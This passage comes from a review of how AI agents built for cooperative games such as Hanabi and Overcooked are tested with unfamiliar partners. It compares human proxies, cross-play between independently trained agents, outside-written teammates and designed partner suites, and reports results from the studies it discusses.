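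The data also seem to leave out games in which the team lost all its lives. Those games score zero, but the lowest score in the collection is 1. The players' true average is therefore probably lower, and the proxies had no examples of how people play when they are about to lose their last life.

The researchers made four proxies, two for each number of players, in two steps:

1. Train a clone on the recorded games, with everything the player has seen so far in the game as its input. Test it in self-play after each pass through the data, and keep the version with the highest score.
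2. Start from the clone and improve it by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone's choices.

The second step, which is a form of human-regularised training, minimises this quantity:

(1 − λ) × [game loss] + λ × D(clone, proxy)

The game loss falls as the proxy learns to score more. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when the clone and the proxy give every action the same probability, and it grows when the proxy gives low probability to actions that the clone is likely to choose. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3.

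The clones needed the second step because they often scored zero when playing with copies of themselves. The two-player clones did so in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. None of the finished proxies scored zero in more than 0.34% of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points in self-play, close to the human average. The three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21, about two points below it.

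Stronger play is no use if the proxy stops playing like a person, so Dizdarević and colleagues ran three checks:

- They paired the proxies with the clones. One three-player clone averaged only 7.19 points with its own copies but 18.92 in a team with two proxies, so the proxies had kept conventions that the clone could follow.
- They had the proxies predict moves in human games held back from training. The proxies were right 63% of the time for two players and 43% to 44% for three, which is three to eight percentage points below the clones.
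- They compared habits. When a hint was possible, the two-player proxies gave one on 45% and 48% of turns, against 47% for people. They also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.

They also repeated the second step without the penalty. The resulting three-player agent averaged 3.99 points with copies of itself and only 6.93 with two proxies. Starting from a human clone is therefore not enough to preserve human conventions. But part of that low score must come from weak play in general, because the agent had lost much of the clone's skill and was slow to relearn the game.

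All of this evidence compares the proxies with recordings or with clones made from recordings. The prediction check is the weakest evidence, because a model can predict most single moves correctly and still produce games that no group of practised players would play. The clones predicted people's moves better than the proxies did, yet they lost up to three quarters of their own games.

### The interface and the first results

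Researchers cannot download the proxies. They register an evaluation in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games, which their agent plays through an online interface. The interface shows the agent only what a player at the table could see. The results go on a public leaderboard. An optional second part tests how well the agent predicts human moves.

Restricting access to the proxies keeps them as held-out partners. With a copy of them, a developer could train an agent to fit their quirks, and a high score would be weak evidence that it could cooperate with anyone else. Access to all the data carries a similar risk, because a developer could use it to build a substitute for the proxies. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent as the best response to a clone made from the full collection, it averaged 22.59 points with the two-player proxies, almost as much as the proxies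 scored with each other (22.76).

Human data are scarce in many practical settings, and they wanted to encourage methods that make good use of small amounts of it, so they released only 3,079 games (1,858 for two players and 1,221 for three), about 2% of the collection. The table gives the average scores of their first entries with the proxies.

| Agent | Trained on the released games? | Two players | Three players |
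|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Yes | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious co-play | No | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | No | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Human-regularised self-play | Yes | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Plain self-play | No | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the H-group conventions | No | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Yes | 2.12 | 3.31 |

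The best two-player agent used off-belief learning and no human games. This method trains an agent to rely on what a hint reveals, without assuming any private convention. Fictitious co-play, which did well with people in Overcooked, came a distant third, though the researchers had the resources to train only one such agent. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played just 100 games, and its results don't show what current models can do.

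The clone came last in both columns, although it predicted human moves better than any other agent without access to the full data. The best response to a clone predicted human moves very badly but cooperated far better. A test partner needs to play like a person, but an ego agent needs to play well with people, which is a different skill.

### The partner who wants tomatoes

Critics of human proxies say that clones miss much of what makes people difficult partners. Yu and colleagues examined games played by the clones from the 2019 Overcooked study, calculating each player's share of the onions put in pots and of the soups delivered. The clones' shares fell within a narrow part of the range found in people's games.

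Those clones work only in kitchens where onions are the only ingredient, so they could not have revealed the problem in Distant Tomato. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote a simple program that always tries to put tomatoes in the pot. With this partner, the HSP agent averaged 278 points, the fictitious co-play agent 16, and the other two agents 20 and 23. With the human clones, however, the HSP agent was level with its best rival in two of the three kitchens.

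The fictitious co-play agent failed because every partner in its training pool had learned to cook only onion soup. Varying the random seed produces cooks who take different routes, but all of them want the same thing. To get round this, Yu and colleagues gave training partners private tastes:

1. Draw random rewards and penalties for events such as picking up a tomato, putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup.
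2. Train a pair of players together, one pursuing these hidden rewards and the other pursuing the ordinary score.
3. Repeat this to get 36 players with private tastes, and keep the 18 that differ most in what they do.
4. Add 18 partners trained for the ordinary score, and train the final agent with the whole pool.

They also proved that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would make it an equilibrium choice. In principle, then, hidden rewards can reproduce any partner who doesn't adapt. The proof does not cover people who adjust to the agent, so this method leaves out adaptation, as a simple clone does.

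Whether the cook who insists on tomatoes belongs in the partner set depends on what the agent is for. The preference is a borderline case of the harmless side goals that ad hoc teamwork allows, since the soup still earns points but takes longer to make. A household robot's purpose would be to satisfy the cook's taste, so a robot that forced onions on the cook would be a bad agent however high it scored. For a team that cares only about output, the preference is a mistake for the agent to work around.

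### Larger datasets and human-regularised training

Defenders of proxies can reply that the Overcooked clones were poor because they were trained on only a handful of games. The Hanabi results support this. With two players, a clone trained on the small released set predicted 46% of human moves, and one trained on the full collection predicted 67%. With three players, the figure rose from 40% to 51%. The better clones were also better training partners. With two players, the best response to a clone scored 22.59 points instead of 19.41, and with three it scored 18.80 instead of 11.89.

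The clones remained fragile even with more data, and the three-player clones still lost most of their games after training on about 46,000 games. Human-regularised training fixed this fragility while reducing accuracy in predicting human moves by only a few percentage points.

However, human-regularised training rewards the proxy for scoring points, so it assumes that people play for points, which Yu and colleagues reject. The assumption does little harm in Hanabi, because practised players who have all studied the same conventions mostly do want a high score. In Distant Tomato, the same reward would push a tomato-loving clone back towards onions, and only the penalty would keep it choosing tomatoes. Human-regularised training therefore answers the complaint that clones are clumsy, but does little to answer the complaint that they lack preferences.

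Models of people capture only part of how people adapt to a partner. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that their proxies react to a partner because each proxy's actions depend on everything it has seen in the game so far, including moves that do not fit its conventions. But the proxies were trained on games in which everyone followed the H-group conventions, so the data contain few examples of how such players respond to a partner who does not. The proxies also learn nothing from one game to the next, whereas a person learns an agent's habits over repeated games.

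Dizdarević and colleagues regard games with people as the ultimate validation of their proxies. They propose an experiment in which people play with the proxies and with other people, to see whether the scores and the players' experience are similar. To test adaptation as well, the experiment would have to let each person play several games in a row with the same partner.

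## The case for testing with independently built agents

Many agents will have to cooperate with other programs, so people are not always the right test partners. Cars from competing manufacturers, for example, will have to deal with one another in traffic. Hu and colleagues used this example to argue for testing an agent with partners that other designers have trained separately by the same learning method. They reason from the designers' position:

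1. Several designers each build an agent. The agents will meet in tasks that nobody can foresee, so the designers cannot settle in advance how to play each one.
2. They can agree on a learning rule, which is a general procedure that takes any cooperative game and produces a way of playing it.
3. They cannot agree on labels. They have no shared names for the game's actions, observations and states, such as "lever three".
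4. Without labels, a learning rule cannot consistently pick one of several ways of playing that differ only in their labels. Separate runs will produce all of them equally often.
5. The designers should therefore agree on the rule that scores highest when everyone uses it under these conditions.

If all this holds, an agent's future partners will be produced by the same rule, and the right test is cross-play between agents from separate training runs. Steps 2 and 3 are the doubtful ones, because they assume that firms share a training method but no vocabulary. Real car makers tend to keep their methods secret, and they share a vocabulary of lanes, signals and traffic laws.

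### Other-play

The learning rule that Hu and colleagues recommend, other-play, relies on the symmetries of a game, meaning the relabellings that leave it unchanged. Suppose a robot has to reach the centre of a square room. Flipping the map upside down and exchanging "up" with "down" gives exactly the same task. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest team score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play instead maximises

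average over all symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling φ. Every symmetry counts equally. In the lever game, this average is what makes the 0.9 lever the better choice.

For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours as the symmetries. In each training game, each player sees the colours in its own random arrangement, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A convention such as "a blue hint means play your first card" then fails in most games, so the agents don't learn it. They can still use hints about a card's number, because the numbers are not rearranged.

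Hu and colleagues also argue that other-play is a "meta-equilibrium", an equilibrium in which designers choose learning rules. If one designer uses other-play, the other cannot do better with a different rule, and no other equilibrium of this kind scores higher. This is because, without labels, any rule amounts to playing a random relabelling of some policy, and other-play picks the policy for which this random mixture scores highest. However, this only gives a designer a reason to use other-play if they expect the other designer to use it too.

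Ad hoc teamwork allows partners that are competent but learned odd habits in self-play, and the ego agent has to cope with those habits. Strict zero-shot coordination excludes such partners. Hu and colleagues also note that ad hoc teamwork research usually has the agent learn about its teammates as they play, while pure zero-shot coordination leaves no time to change a policy after training.

### Ties that relabelling cannot break

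The equilibrium proof assumes that other-play has a single best answer in every game. Treutlein and colleagues showed that it can have several, using a two-round game in which two players each pull one of two levers per round. The players gain a point when they match and lose one when they don't, and each sees what the other did before the second round.

In the first round, the players can only guess, so they average zero points. If they match, they can guarantee another match in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they guess again. Players who share either plan average half a point a game. But if one repeats and the other switches, they always fail to match in the second round after matching in the first, so they average minus half a point. If training settles on each plan half the time, cross-play averages zero.

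Treutlein and colleagues suggest that such ties may explain much of why the basic version of other-play scored more than eight points lower in cross-play than in self-play in Hanabi.

Treutlein and colleagues also worked out a remedy. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with a neural network that has fixed random weights, and keeps the highest-scoring one. All designers use the same network, so they break ties the same way. Treutlein and colleagues proved that this is the best possible solution to the problem as they formalised it, and in two small games it brought cross-play scores close to the theoretical maximum.

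They still find the remedy unsatisfactory, because a shared random network is itself an arbitrary arrangement made in advance, which zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid. They concluded that the formal problem was the wrong one and revised it so that designers may share high-level ideas but no random seeds, parameters or code, and each writes their own implementation. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Under the revised problem, cross-play between several seeds of one program is too easy a test. Wolski and colleagues moved towards a harder one by training 22 implementations of one method.

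### Cross-play between agents from one method

Changing only the random seed makes agents minimally independent, and even that can be enough to ruin cooperation. Hu and colleagues' four Hanabi variants, which scored nearly the same in self-play but very differently in cross-play, all came from the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then a leading self-play method. They differed in whether training included other-play and whether it included an extra task in which the agent predicts if its own cards are playable. Each variant had twelve agents, trained with three seeds for each of four network designs.

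| Variant | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-play raised the cross-play score a great deal, but card prediction, which has nothing to do with symmetry, raised it slightly more.

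The last column shows how much a single agent can affect the average score. Twelve agents make 132 ordered pairs, and each agent is in 22 of them. The two averages imply that the worst agent trained with other-play alone scored only about half a point a game with the other eleven, as did the worst agent trained with card prediction alone. Without the worst agents, adding other-play to card prediction raises the average by 1.4 points instead of 4.4.

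Agents with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly under other-play, but different strategies appeared as the networks grew more complex. A cross-play score therefore depends on how much variety the researchers allowed between runs.

Hu and colleagues regard cross-play as a first test that is easy to run. They argue that an agent that fails with agents from other runs of its own method is unlikely to cooperate with agents from a different method, let alone with people. They checked this with 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting the points a team had when it lost its last life. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

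The self-play agent did well in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seeds, averaging 20.99, but it scored low with people. Good cross-play results of this kind are therefore weak evidence that an agent will coordinate well with people.

### Partners from other methods

Agents trained by other methods are more independent test partners than agents trained by the same method. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, used both in two-player Hanabi. They point out that same-method cross-play is objective and easy to run but doesn't show how an agent will do with agents trained by other methods, while cross-method results depend on which methods the tester includes.

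They trained ten agents with each of three self-play methods, known as IQL, VDN and SAD, and paired all 30 with one another.

| Method | Cross-play with the same method | Cross-play with the other two methods |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 13.55 | 12.39 |
| VDN | 7.70 | 9.97 |
| SAD | 14.12 | 11.32 |

IQL and SAD agents did better with partners trained by their own method, but VDN agents did better with partners trained by other methods. If it makes little difference who moves first, the averages imply that VDN agents scored about 11 points with IQL agents, well above what they scored with each other. Agents can therefore do well with partners from other methods without doing well with partners from their own, although poor performance within a method may still be a useful warning sign.

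SAD's same-method score of 14.12 is also far above the 2.52 that Hu and colleagues measured. Part of the reason may be that the twelve earlier agents had four network designs. This time, other-play also lowered both kinds of cross-play score for all three methods. "Cross-play with the same method" is evidently not a standard test whose results can be compared across laboratories.

To see what makes a pairing work, Yu and colleagues had agents play with new partners and measured how often each agent's training partner (in self-play, the agent itself) would have made the same move as the new one. This rate of agreement had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.91 with the pair's score. Self-play agents therefore do well with new partners mostly to the extent that those partners play like them.

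The main objection to same-method cross-play is that agents from one method can share conventions that outsiders lack, so the test overstates how well they coordinate with new partners. The other-play agents in *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) are a clear example. In two-player Hanabi, they averaged 21.77 points with other runs of their own method, but only 8.55 with a clone of human players and 4.05 with an agent called Color Bot.

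Color Bot was also trained with other-play, with a temporary bonus for giving colour hints, so it was not a complete outsider. Suppose the red 1 and 2 are on the table and a player has just drawn the red 3. Most other-play agents would hint "3" to get it played, whereas Color Bot would hint "red". Other-play shuffles the colours, but this does not rule out either habit, because no relabelling turns colours into ranks. One of the twelve original other-play runs had ended up with a similar colour-based style, and it was the worst partner for the rest. Hanabi thus has a close counterpart to the tie that Treutlein and colleagues built into a toy game.

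At level 1 of off-belief learning, the agent takes hints literally because it reads its partner's past moves as if they had been random. At level 2 it reads them as if a level 1 agent had made them, and so on. In theory, every training run at a given level arrives at the same policy. These were the average scores in the three-player game in 2021, with ten runs of each method:

| Method | With its own copies | With two other runs | With the human clone |
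|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 22.71 | 22.50 | 14.09 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.38 | 23.02 | 13.88 |

Level 4 beat other-play by 5.7 points in cross-play but by only 1.7 when paired with the clone. Between levels 2 and 4, the agents got slightly better at playing with one another but no better at playing with the clone.

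With three players, the makeup of the team also matters. For cross-play, Hu and colleagues combined agents from three different runs, because they found this harder than combining two copies of one agent with one of another. For the clone, they averaged the scores of teams with two copies of the agent and one clone and teams with one agent and two clones. Every team with the clone therefore included two identical players, which made the arrangement easier than in cross-play, but the scores in the clone column are still much lower. Some of that is due to the clone's weaker play, since three copies of it averaged only 17.46.

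A method can get a perfect result in same-method cross-play even if it coordinates poorly with unfamiliar partners. For example, if a developer fixed the random seed, every training run would produce the same agent, so the method's cross-play score would equal its self-play score.

The defence of same-method cross-play is that a test should match the partners an agent will really have, and sometimes those partners will be built alike. A company may retrain its warehouse robots every few months and need each new version to work with older ones still in service. Several firms may build on the same published method, or a regulator may require them to. Treutlein and colleagues accept that even an arbitrary tie-break could be reasonable if a central authority can recommend it to everyone. In such cases a shared convention is an advantage, and low scores with agents built differently don't matter.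 But this defence depends on who will build the partners, so a paper that reports only same-method cross-play should explain why it expects them to be built with the same method.

### Teammates written by outsiders

Even partners made with a new method usually come from the laboratory that built the ego agent. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues first wrote four teammates of their own for a pursuit game, in which four predators surround a randomly moving prey on a grid. They worried that this set was limited and possibly biased, since they had designed it with ad hoc teamwork in mind, so they wanted teammates from other developers.

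They therefore added programs by computer science students at Bar-Ilan University, who were assigned to write a team of predators that caught the prey as fast as possible. Nobody mentioned ad hoc teamwork to the students. From one class of 41, the researchers kept the 12 best programs that caught the prey in under 15 steps on average on a small grid. From a later class of 31, they kept 29 programs, dropping one that never caught the prey and one that took too long to compute its moves.

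Barrett and colleagues also calculated how much the ego agent knows about a teammate's behaviour before they meet:

knowledge = 1 − JS(true, predicted) / JS(true, uniform)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is used to compare the teammate's true action probabilities with the ego agent's prediction and with a uniform guess, which treats all actions as equally likely. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than the uniform guess scores 0.

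An agent that knew only the four handwritten programs scored 0.36 with teammates from that set, 0.16 with the 12 selected student programs and 0.10 with the broader set of 29. The students' programs behaved in ways that the researchers' own did not cover. But when the agent had learned models of every program in the broader set except its current teammate, it scored 0.28, close to the 0.30 it scored with that teammate included. The students' programs evidently resembled one another, perhaps because the students all had the same assignment.

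For robot soccer, Barrett and colleagues used seven teams, six of them from the top eight in the 2013 simulation league of RoboCup, an annual robotics competition. The seventh was agent2d, a basic team. Many entrants build their own teams on agent2d, so teams from different developers may still share code.

None of these programmers had prepared their agents for strangers, so their programs suit ad hoc teamwork better than they suit the argument for other-play. RoboCup's drop-in player competition came closer to that argument's premises, because its entrants knew they would have unfamiliar teammates. *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition* (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016) describes the contests from 2013 to 2015, which had 56 entries from 30 organisations. All the teams used the same model of humanoid robot, so they differed mainly in software. In 2014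 and 2015, each five-a-side game was meant to have ten robots from ten different teams. The organisers announced the line-ups between half an hour and a few hours before each match and told entrants not to make arrangements with one another.

In the main tournament, all five robots on a team run the same organisation's software, which makes it the closest equivalent to self-play. Success there was a poor predictor of success with unfamiliar teammates. The correlation between teams' ranks in the main tournament and the drop-in competition was 0.73 in 2013, when only six teams entered the drop-in competition, but 0.30 in 2014 and 0.36 in 2015. The team from UNSW in Australia won the main tournament in both 2014 and 2015 but came ninth in the drop-in competition both times.

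That does not prove its robot was a bad teammate. The drop-in ranking combined match results with marks from human judges, who were told to look for teamwork. The judges placed the UNSW robot second in 2014 and fifth in 2015, so its match results lowered its overall ranking. Every robot on a team gets the same match result, and each entrant was scheduled for only six to eight games, so luck with teammates and opponents could easily move a robot several places.

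The competition also tested what happens when designers do have shared labels. The league prescribed a format for wireless messages in which robots report where they are, where the ball is and what role they intend to play. Of the 19 teams that described how they used these messages in 2015, seven ignored them all and three first checked whether they were plausible. Robots often misjudge their own position, so a message can follow the format and still be wrong. The German team B-Human programmed its robot to compare a teammate's reports of the ball with its own sightings, and to rely on the teammate only after several reports agreed. Other-play doesn't account for this kind of unreliability, because relabelling a partner's actions doesn't change how competent the partner is.

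Even here the partners were not fully independent. Three of the top four entrants in 2014 had built on B-Human's published software, though other teams that used it did much worse.

After each of the 2014 and 2015 drop-in contests, the five best robots played as a team against the main tournament's champion. In 2014 they lost 4–2, a respectable result against a side that had let in one goal in seven games. In 2015 they lost 5–0, and several of them often went for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that the programmers had designed the robots to guard against unreliable teammates, and that the robots could not adjust to good ones.

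## The case for a designed set of test partners

An evaluator who relies on volunteers, students' programs or competition entrants can't choose which styles of play they bring, and may miss the rarer ones. Some researchers therefore prefer to design a set of test partners that covers the ways of playing an agent may meet, then keep the set unchanged and share it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, a public toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination, argue for a designed set of test partners by objecting to the alternatives. They say that human players and human data cost too much, and that self-play agents are too alike. Changing the random seed, the training settings and even the network design may make little difference. When Wang and colleagues plotted what such agents did in the kitchen, their behaviour was similar.

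Cross-play between finished agents can also be unfair, because some of the test partners may come from an ego agent's own training pool. If the evaluator removes those partners for that agent alone, the candidates no longer all face the same partners. A fixed set of partners that no candidate trained with keeps the partners the same for every candidate, as Stone and colleagues' Evaluate procedure requires.

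### How ZSC-Eval builds its partners

Wang and colleagues assume that a reward function can stand for a partner's habits. A cook who likes fetching onions, for instance, is one who gets extra points for it. Their procedure for Overcooked has eight steps:

1. List the events that matter in the kitchen, such as taking an onion from its crate, putting an ingredient in a pot, delivering a soup or standing still.
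2. Draw a random set of weights on these events. No weight may exceed 20 in size, and at most three may differ from zero.
3. Train two players together. One pursues the ordinary score plus the weighted events and becomes a candidate test partner. The other pursues only the ordinary score, so it learns an approximate best response to that candidate.
4. Repeat this to get up to 194 candidates, and discard any that cannot deliver a soup even with their own best response.
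5. Let each candidate play with its best response, and count how often the best response triggers each event.
6. Choose the subset of candidates whose best responses differ most by these counts.
7. For each chosen partner, add an earlier version from its training, with which the best response scores about half as much.
8. Train best responses to the final set, which later serve to normalise the scores.

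The reward in step 3 is

r_w = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m,

where r is the ordinary reward, φ_j is 1 when event j happens and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the weight on that event. Keeping r in the sum is meant to prevent sabotage. A cook with a weight of −20 on deliveries loses as much by delivering a soup as the team earns from it, so it has good reason to leave deliveries to the other cook. It still gains when the other cook makes them.

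Step 6 requires a measure of how diverse a whole set of partners is. Let θ_i be the list of event counts for the best response to partner i. The similarity of two best responses is the dot product K_ij = θ_i · θ_j, and the diversity of a set is the determinant of its matrix K. This determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the lists θ_i. If two lists point the same way, the box is flat and the determinant is zero. There are too many subsets to try them all, so Wang and colleagues draw many at random, favouring those with large determinants, and keep the one with the largest.

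The final set has 20 or 30 partners, depending on the kitchen, and an ego agent plays 50 games with each. Larger teams multiply the number of combinations to test. In a football game where the ego agent had one or two unfamiliar teammates at a time, just six test partners gave 168 combinations.

### Cooks who look different but need the same help

Wang and colleagues choose partners by what the best response to each partner does, rather than by what the partner does. A made-up kitchen with three cooks shows why. Ana and Ben both fill the pots, but Ben also keeps putting dishes down on the counter, which neither helps nor hurts. Cleo only serves soup.

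| Cook | What the cook does in a game | What the best response does |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Puts 9 onions in pots | Serves 3 soups |
| Ben | Puts 9 onions in pots and 12 dishes on the counter | Serves 3 soups |
| Cleo | Serves 3 soups | Puts 9 onions in pots |

Suppose the test has room for two partners. For a pair with event lists a and b, the determinant is (a·a)(b·b) − (a·b)².

| Pair | Determinant from the cooks' own behaviour | Determinant from their best responses |
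|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 81 × 225 − 81² = 11,664 | 9 × 9 − 9² = 0 |
| Ana and Cleo | 81 × 9 − 0 = 729 | 9 × 81 − 0 = 729 |
| Ben and Cleo | 225 × 9 − 0 = 2,025 | 9 × 81 − 0 = 729 |

If we choose test partners by how the cooks themselves behave, we pick Ana and Ben, and an ego agent that can only serve soup would pass the whole test. Choosing partners by the best response to each cook always includes Cleo.

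Part of the problem is the units, because Ben's twelve dishes outweigh all the other event counts. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows ZSC-Eval's method but first divides each event count by the highest count in the pool. With that correction, choosing by the cooks' own behaviour would pick Ben and Cleo. Choosing by best responses rejects the pair Ana and Ben with or without the correction, since their best responses are identical.

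Wang and colleagues compared the two criteria on 176 candidates in Coordination Ring and found that choosing partners by best responses gave sets with more varied best responses. This result was nearly guaranteed, because they measured the same quantity they had maximised. The partners chosen this way also used the counter more often, which is more informative because no partner in the pool got any reward or penalty for using it.

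### Minimum coverage sets

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2024) offers a way to think about how many partners a complete test would need. It defines a coverage set as a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible partner. A coverage set is minimum if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. An agent that can play every policy in such a set, and can tell which one is a best response to its partner, will do as well as possible with anyone.

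In one of their examples, two players each choose one of three actions and receive the score in the matching cell of a payoff table.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Ego agent plays 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Ego agent plays 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Small differences in a partner's behaviour can matter more than large ones. A partner that always plays action 1 behaves very differently from one that picks at random between actions 1 and 2, yet action 1 is the best response to both. With the random partner, action 1 averages 5 points, against 3 for action 2 and 4 for action 3. If the random partner plays action 1 only 37% of the time and action 2 otherwise, the best response switches to action 3, which the partner never plays.

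The minimum coverage set here consists of "always 1", "always 2" and "always 3". Rahman and colleagues use the idea to choose training partners, taking one from each group that shares a best response. The same logic suggests that a test needs at least one partner from each group, and that a second partner from the same group adds less than one from a new group.

A designed set of test partners would be useful because an agent can know how to respond to each partner without knowing when to use each response. An agent may recognise a partner that always plays 1 almost at once, but take many rounds to recognise one that plays at random. Testing it with only the first partner would overrate it.

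Finding a minimum coverage set is hard even in small games. Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, L-BRDiv, trains partners and responses in matched pairs. Each partner and each response must score higher with its own match than with any other. In the game above, L-BRDiv found all three responses, while two earlier methods found only two. Those methods search for partners that do badly with each other's responses, so they tend to miss compromises such as action 3, which earns at least 4 points with anyone. In a grid game with six possible orders for collecting objects, L-BRDiv found five of the six in three training runs and four in another. In a full-sized kitchen, where nobody knows how many responses there are, a designed set can only approximate full coverage.

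### What recent suites contain

The most varied suite so far belongs to *JaxAHT*, released in September 2026. It covers Overcooked, Hanabi and Level-Based Foraging, a game in which players move around a grid and collect food, often by loading it together. For each game the suite includes trained partners, some from ordinary self-play and others from methods that aim for variety, among them L-BRDiv and the method behind Sarkar and colleagues' CoMeDi agent. The other partners depend on the game:

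| Game | Hand-written partners | Partners derived from human play |
|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | Twelve strategies, such as going for the nearest food or refusing to approach food until the other player is beside it | A model trained on new recordings of people and then improved by human-regularised training |
| Overcooked | An onion carrier, a plate carrier and a cook who does every job | Clones of the players that Carroll and colleagues recorded |
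| Hanabi | Eight rule-based players, from cautious to reckless | None of its own; users go to Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies |

The foraging recordings come from 180 people recruited online, who played with simple programs instead of with one another. The researchers dropped people who seemed not to be trying, which left 1,299 games.

The researchers then checked the suite's diversity in two ways. First, they trained a best response to each partner and had every best response play with every partner. If partners need different responses, pairings of a partner with its own best response should score higher than other pairings. They generally did, but some groups of partners, especially the self-play agents, also scored well with each other's best responses. Those partners partly duplicate one another, so averaging over the suite counts what they have in common more than once.

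The second check measures behaviour directly, since two best responses can fail to transfer simply because they are brittle. The researchers trained a classifier to identify from a recorded game which partner and best response were playing, and plotted its internal representation of each game. In Coordination Ring, the pairs fell into largely separate regions of the plot.

Each check covers a weakness in the other. Ana and Ben would easily pass the behavioural check because Ben visibly fiddles with the dishes, but the score table would show that their best responses are interchangeable. A classifier trained to find differences will use any difference, whether or not it matters for cooperation, so the score table is better evidence that partners require different responses.

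Other suites separate training partners from test partners more carefully. In *Assistax* (2025), Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues simulate a robot that helps a person with tasks such as feeding or brushing teeth. For each task they trained 630 simulated people, who vary in how much force, speed and repeated contact they like, in disabilities such as tremor or weak joints, and in the conventions they picked up while training with a robot. The robot under test trains with only the five who care most about speed and is then tested with the other 625.

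Hinckeldey and colleagues chose this split to be hard, and performance clearly dropped with the new people. The drop was much smaller when they trained with more people or picked the two groups at random, so its size depends partly on how they chose the split. Almost all of the drop came from failing to satisfy people's preferences. The robot receives those preferences from the simulation, so its difficulty was in acting on unfamiliar ones, not in guessing them.

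Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) test models that are supposed to adapt to a partner from the record of play so far, with no further training. In their benchmark, ICRL4AHT, introduced in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, all 80 training partners are learned agents, and all the test partners are hand-written programs from four families. One track puts new partners in familiar kitchens, and a harder track changes both the partner and the kitchen. Both tracks use the same test families, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the new kitchen adds to the difficulty.

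The four families differ in how much they get done without help, and this difference affects the results more than anything else. With the most self-sufficient partners, the two main models scored 40 points in four of the six familiar kitchens, but an ego agent acting at random scored between 35 and 40 in the same four. With the least self-sufficient partners, neither model averaged more than 1 point in any familiar kitchen. Partners who can do the whole job alone are poor tests of cooperation, however different they look from the training partners. A score near zero is informative only if some other player could have done better with that partner, which is why Wang and colleagues discard candidates that fail even with their best response.

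Yang and colleagues study kitchens in which each cook sees only a small window around itself, so the partner is often out of sight. They choose 12 test partners for each kitchen. In Overcooked, the 12 come from a pool of 60 candidates with preferences from ZSC-Eval's list. The pool for Burrito, another cooking game, is built from nine preferences in three groups of three. Each candidate likes or dislikes each of the three activities in one group, which gives only 3 × 2³ = 24 candidates. Combining all nine preferences freely would have given 512. No candidate has preferences from more than one group, so none of the selected test partners does either.

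### Who decides what counts as different

The main objection to this approach is that it depends on the designer's choices. Wang and colleagues concede that the event list needs careful manual work, is hard to make complete and may not represent the partners an agent will meet.

Their published list for Overcooked has six events that a partner can have a preference about. Each partner can have at most three preferences, which allows 274 combinations. Partners with the same preferences differ only in how much weight they give the ordinary score. The list includes taking onions but not taking tomatoes, so it could produce only by accident a partner like the tomato-loving cook that several agents did poorly with in Yu, Gao and colleagues' kitchen. Yang and colleagues added a tomato event.

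ZSC-Eval counts how much a player moves but not in which direction. In Coordination Ring, two best responses that circle the kitchen in opposite directions can therefore have identical event counts, and the selection step would then reject one of their partners as a duplicate.

The list of counted events also limits how large a varied set can be. If there are more partners than events, the determinant is zero whatever the partners do. Wang and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they enlarged the set from two partners to 15. The determinant rose and then fell, probably because the added partners' event counts overlapped with those of partners already chosen.

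Defenders of designed sets can answer that every partner set reflects somebody's choices, and an event list at least puts them in writing. If tomatoes are missing from the list, a critic can point that out and the next researcher can add them. Nobody can inspect a random seed or a group of volunteers in the same way. Writing a reward is also much less work than programming a partner by hand. Combining sources, as JaxAHT does, reduces the dependence on any single list, since a hand-programmed partner such as an onion carrier doesn't need to emerge from a reward.

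That is a good defence of publishing the list, but it doesn't show that any existing list is adequate. 

### Rare partners and common ones

A designed set that covers many ways of playing does not show how common each one is. Sarkar and colleagues saw three conventions in Coordination Ring, but most of their 25 players followed the same one. A set with one partner for each convention would give all three equal weight.

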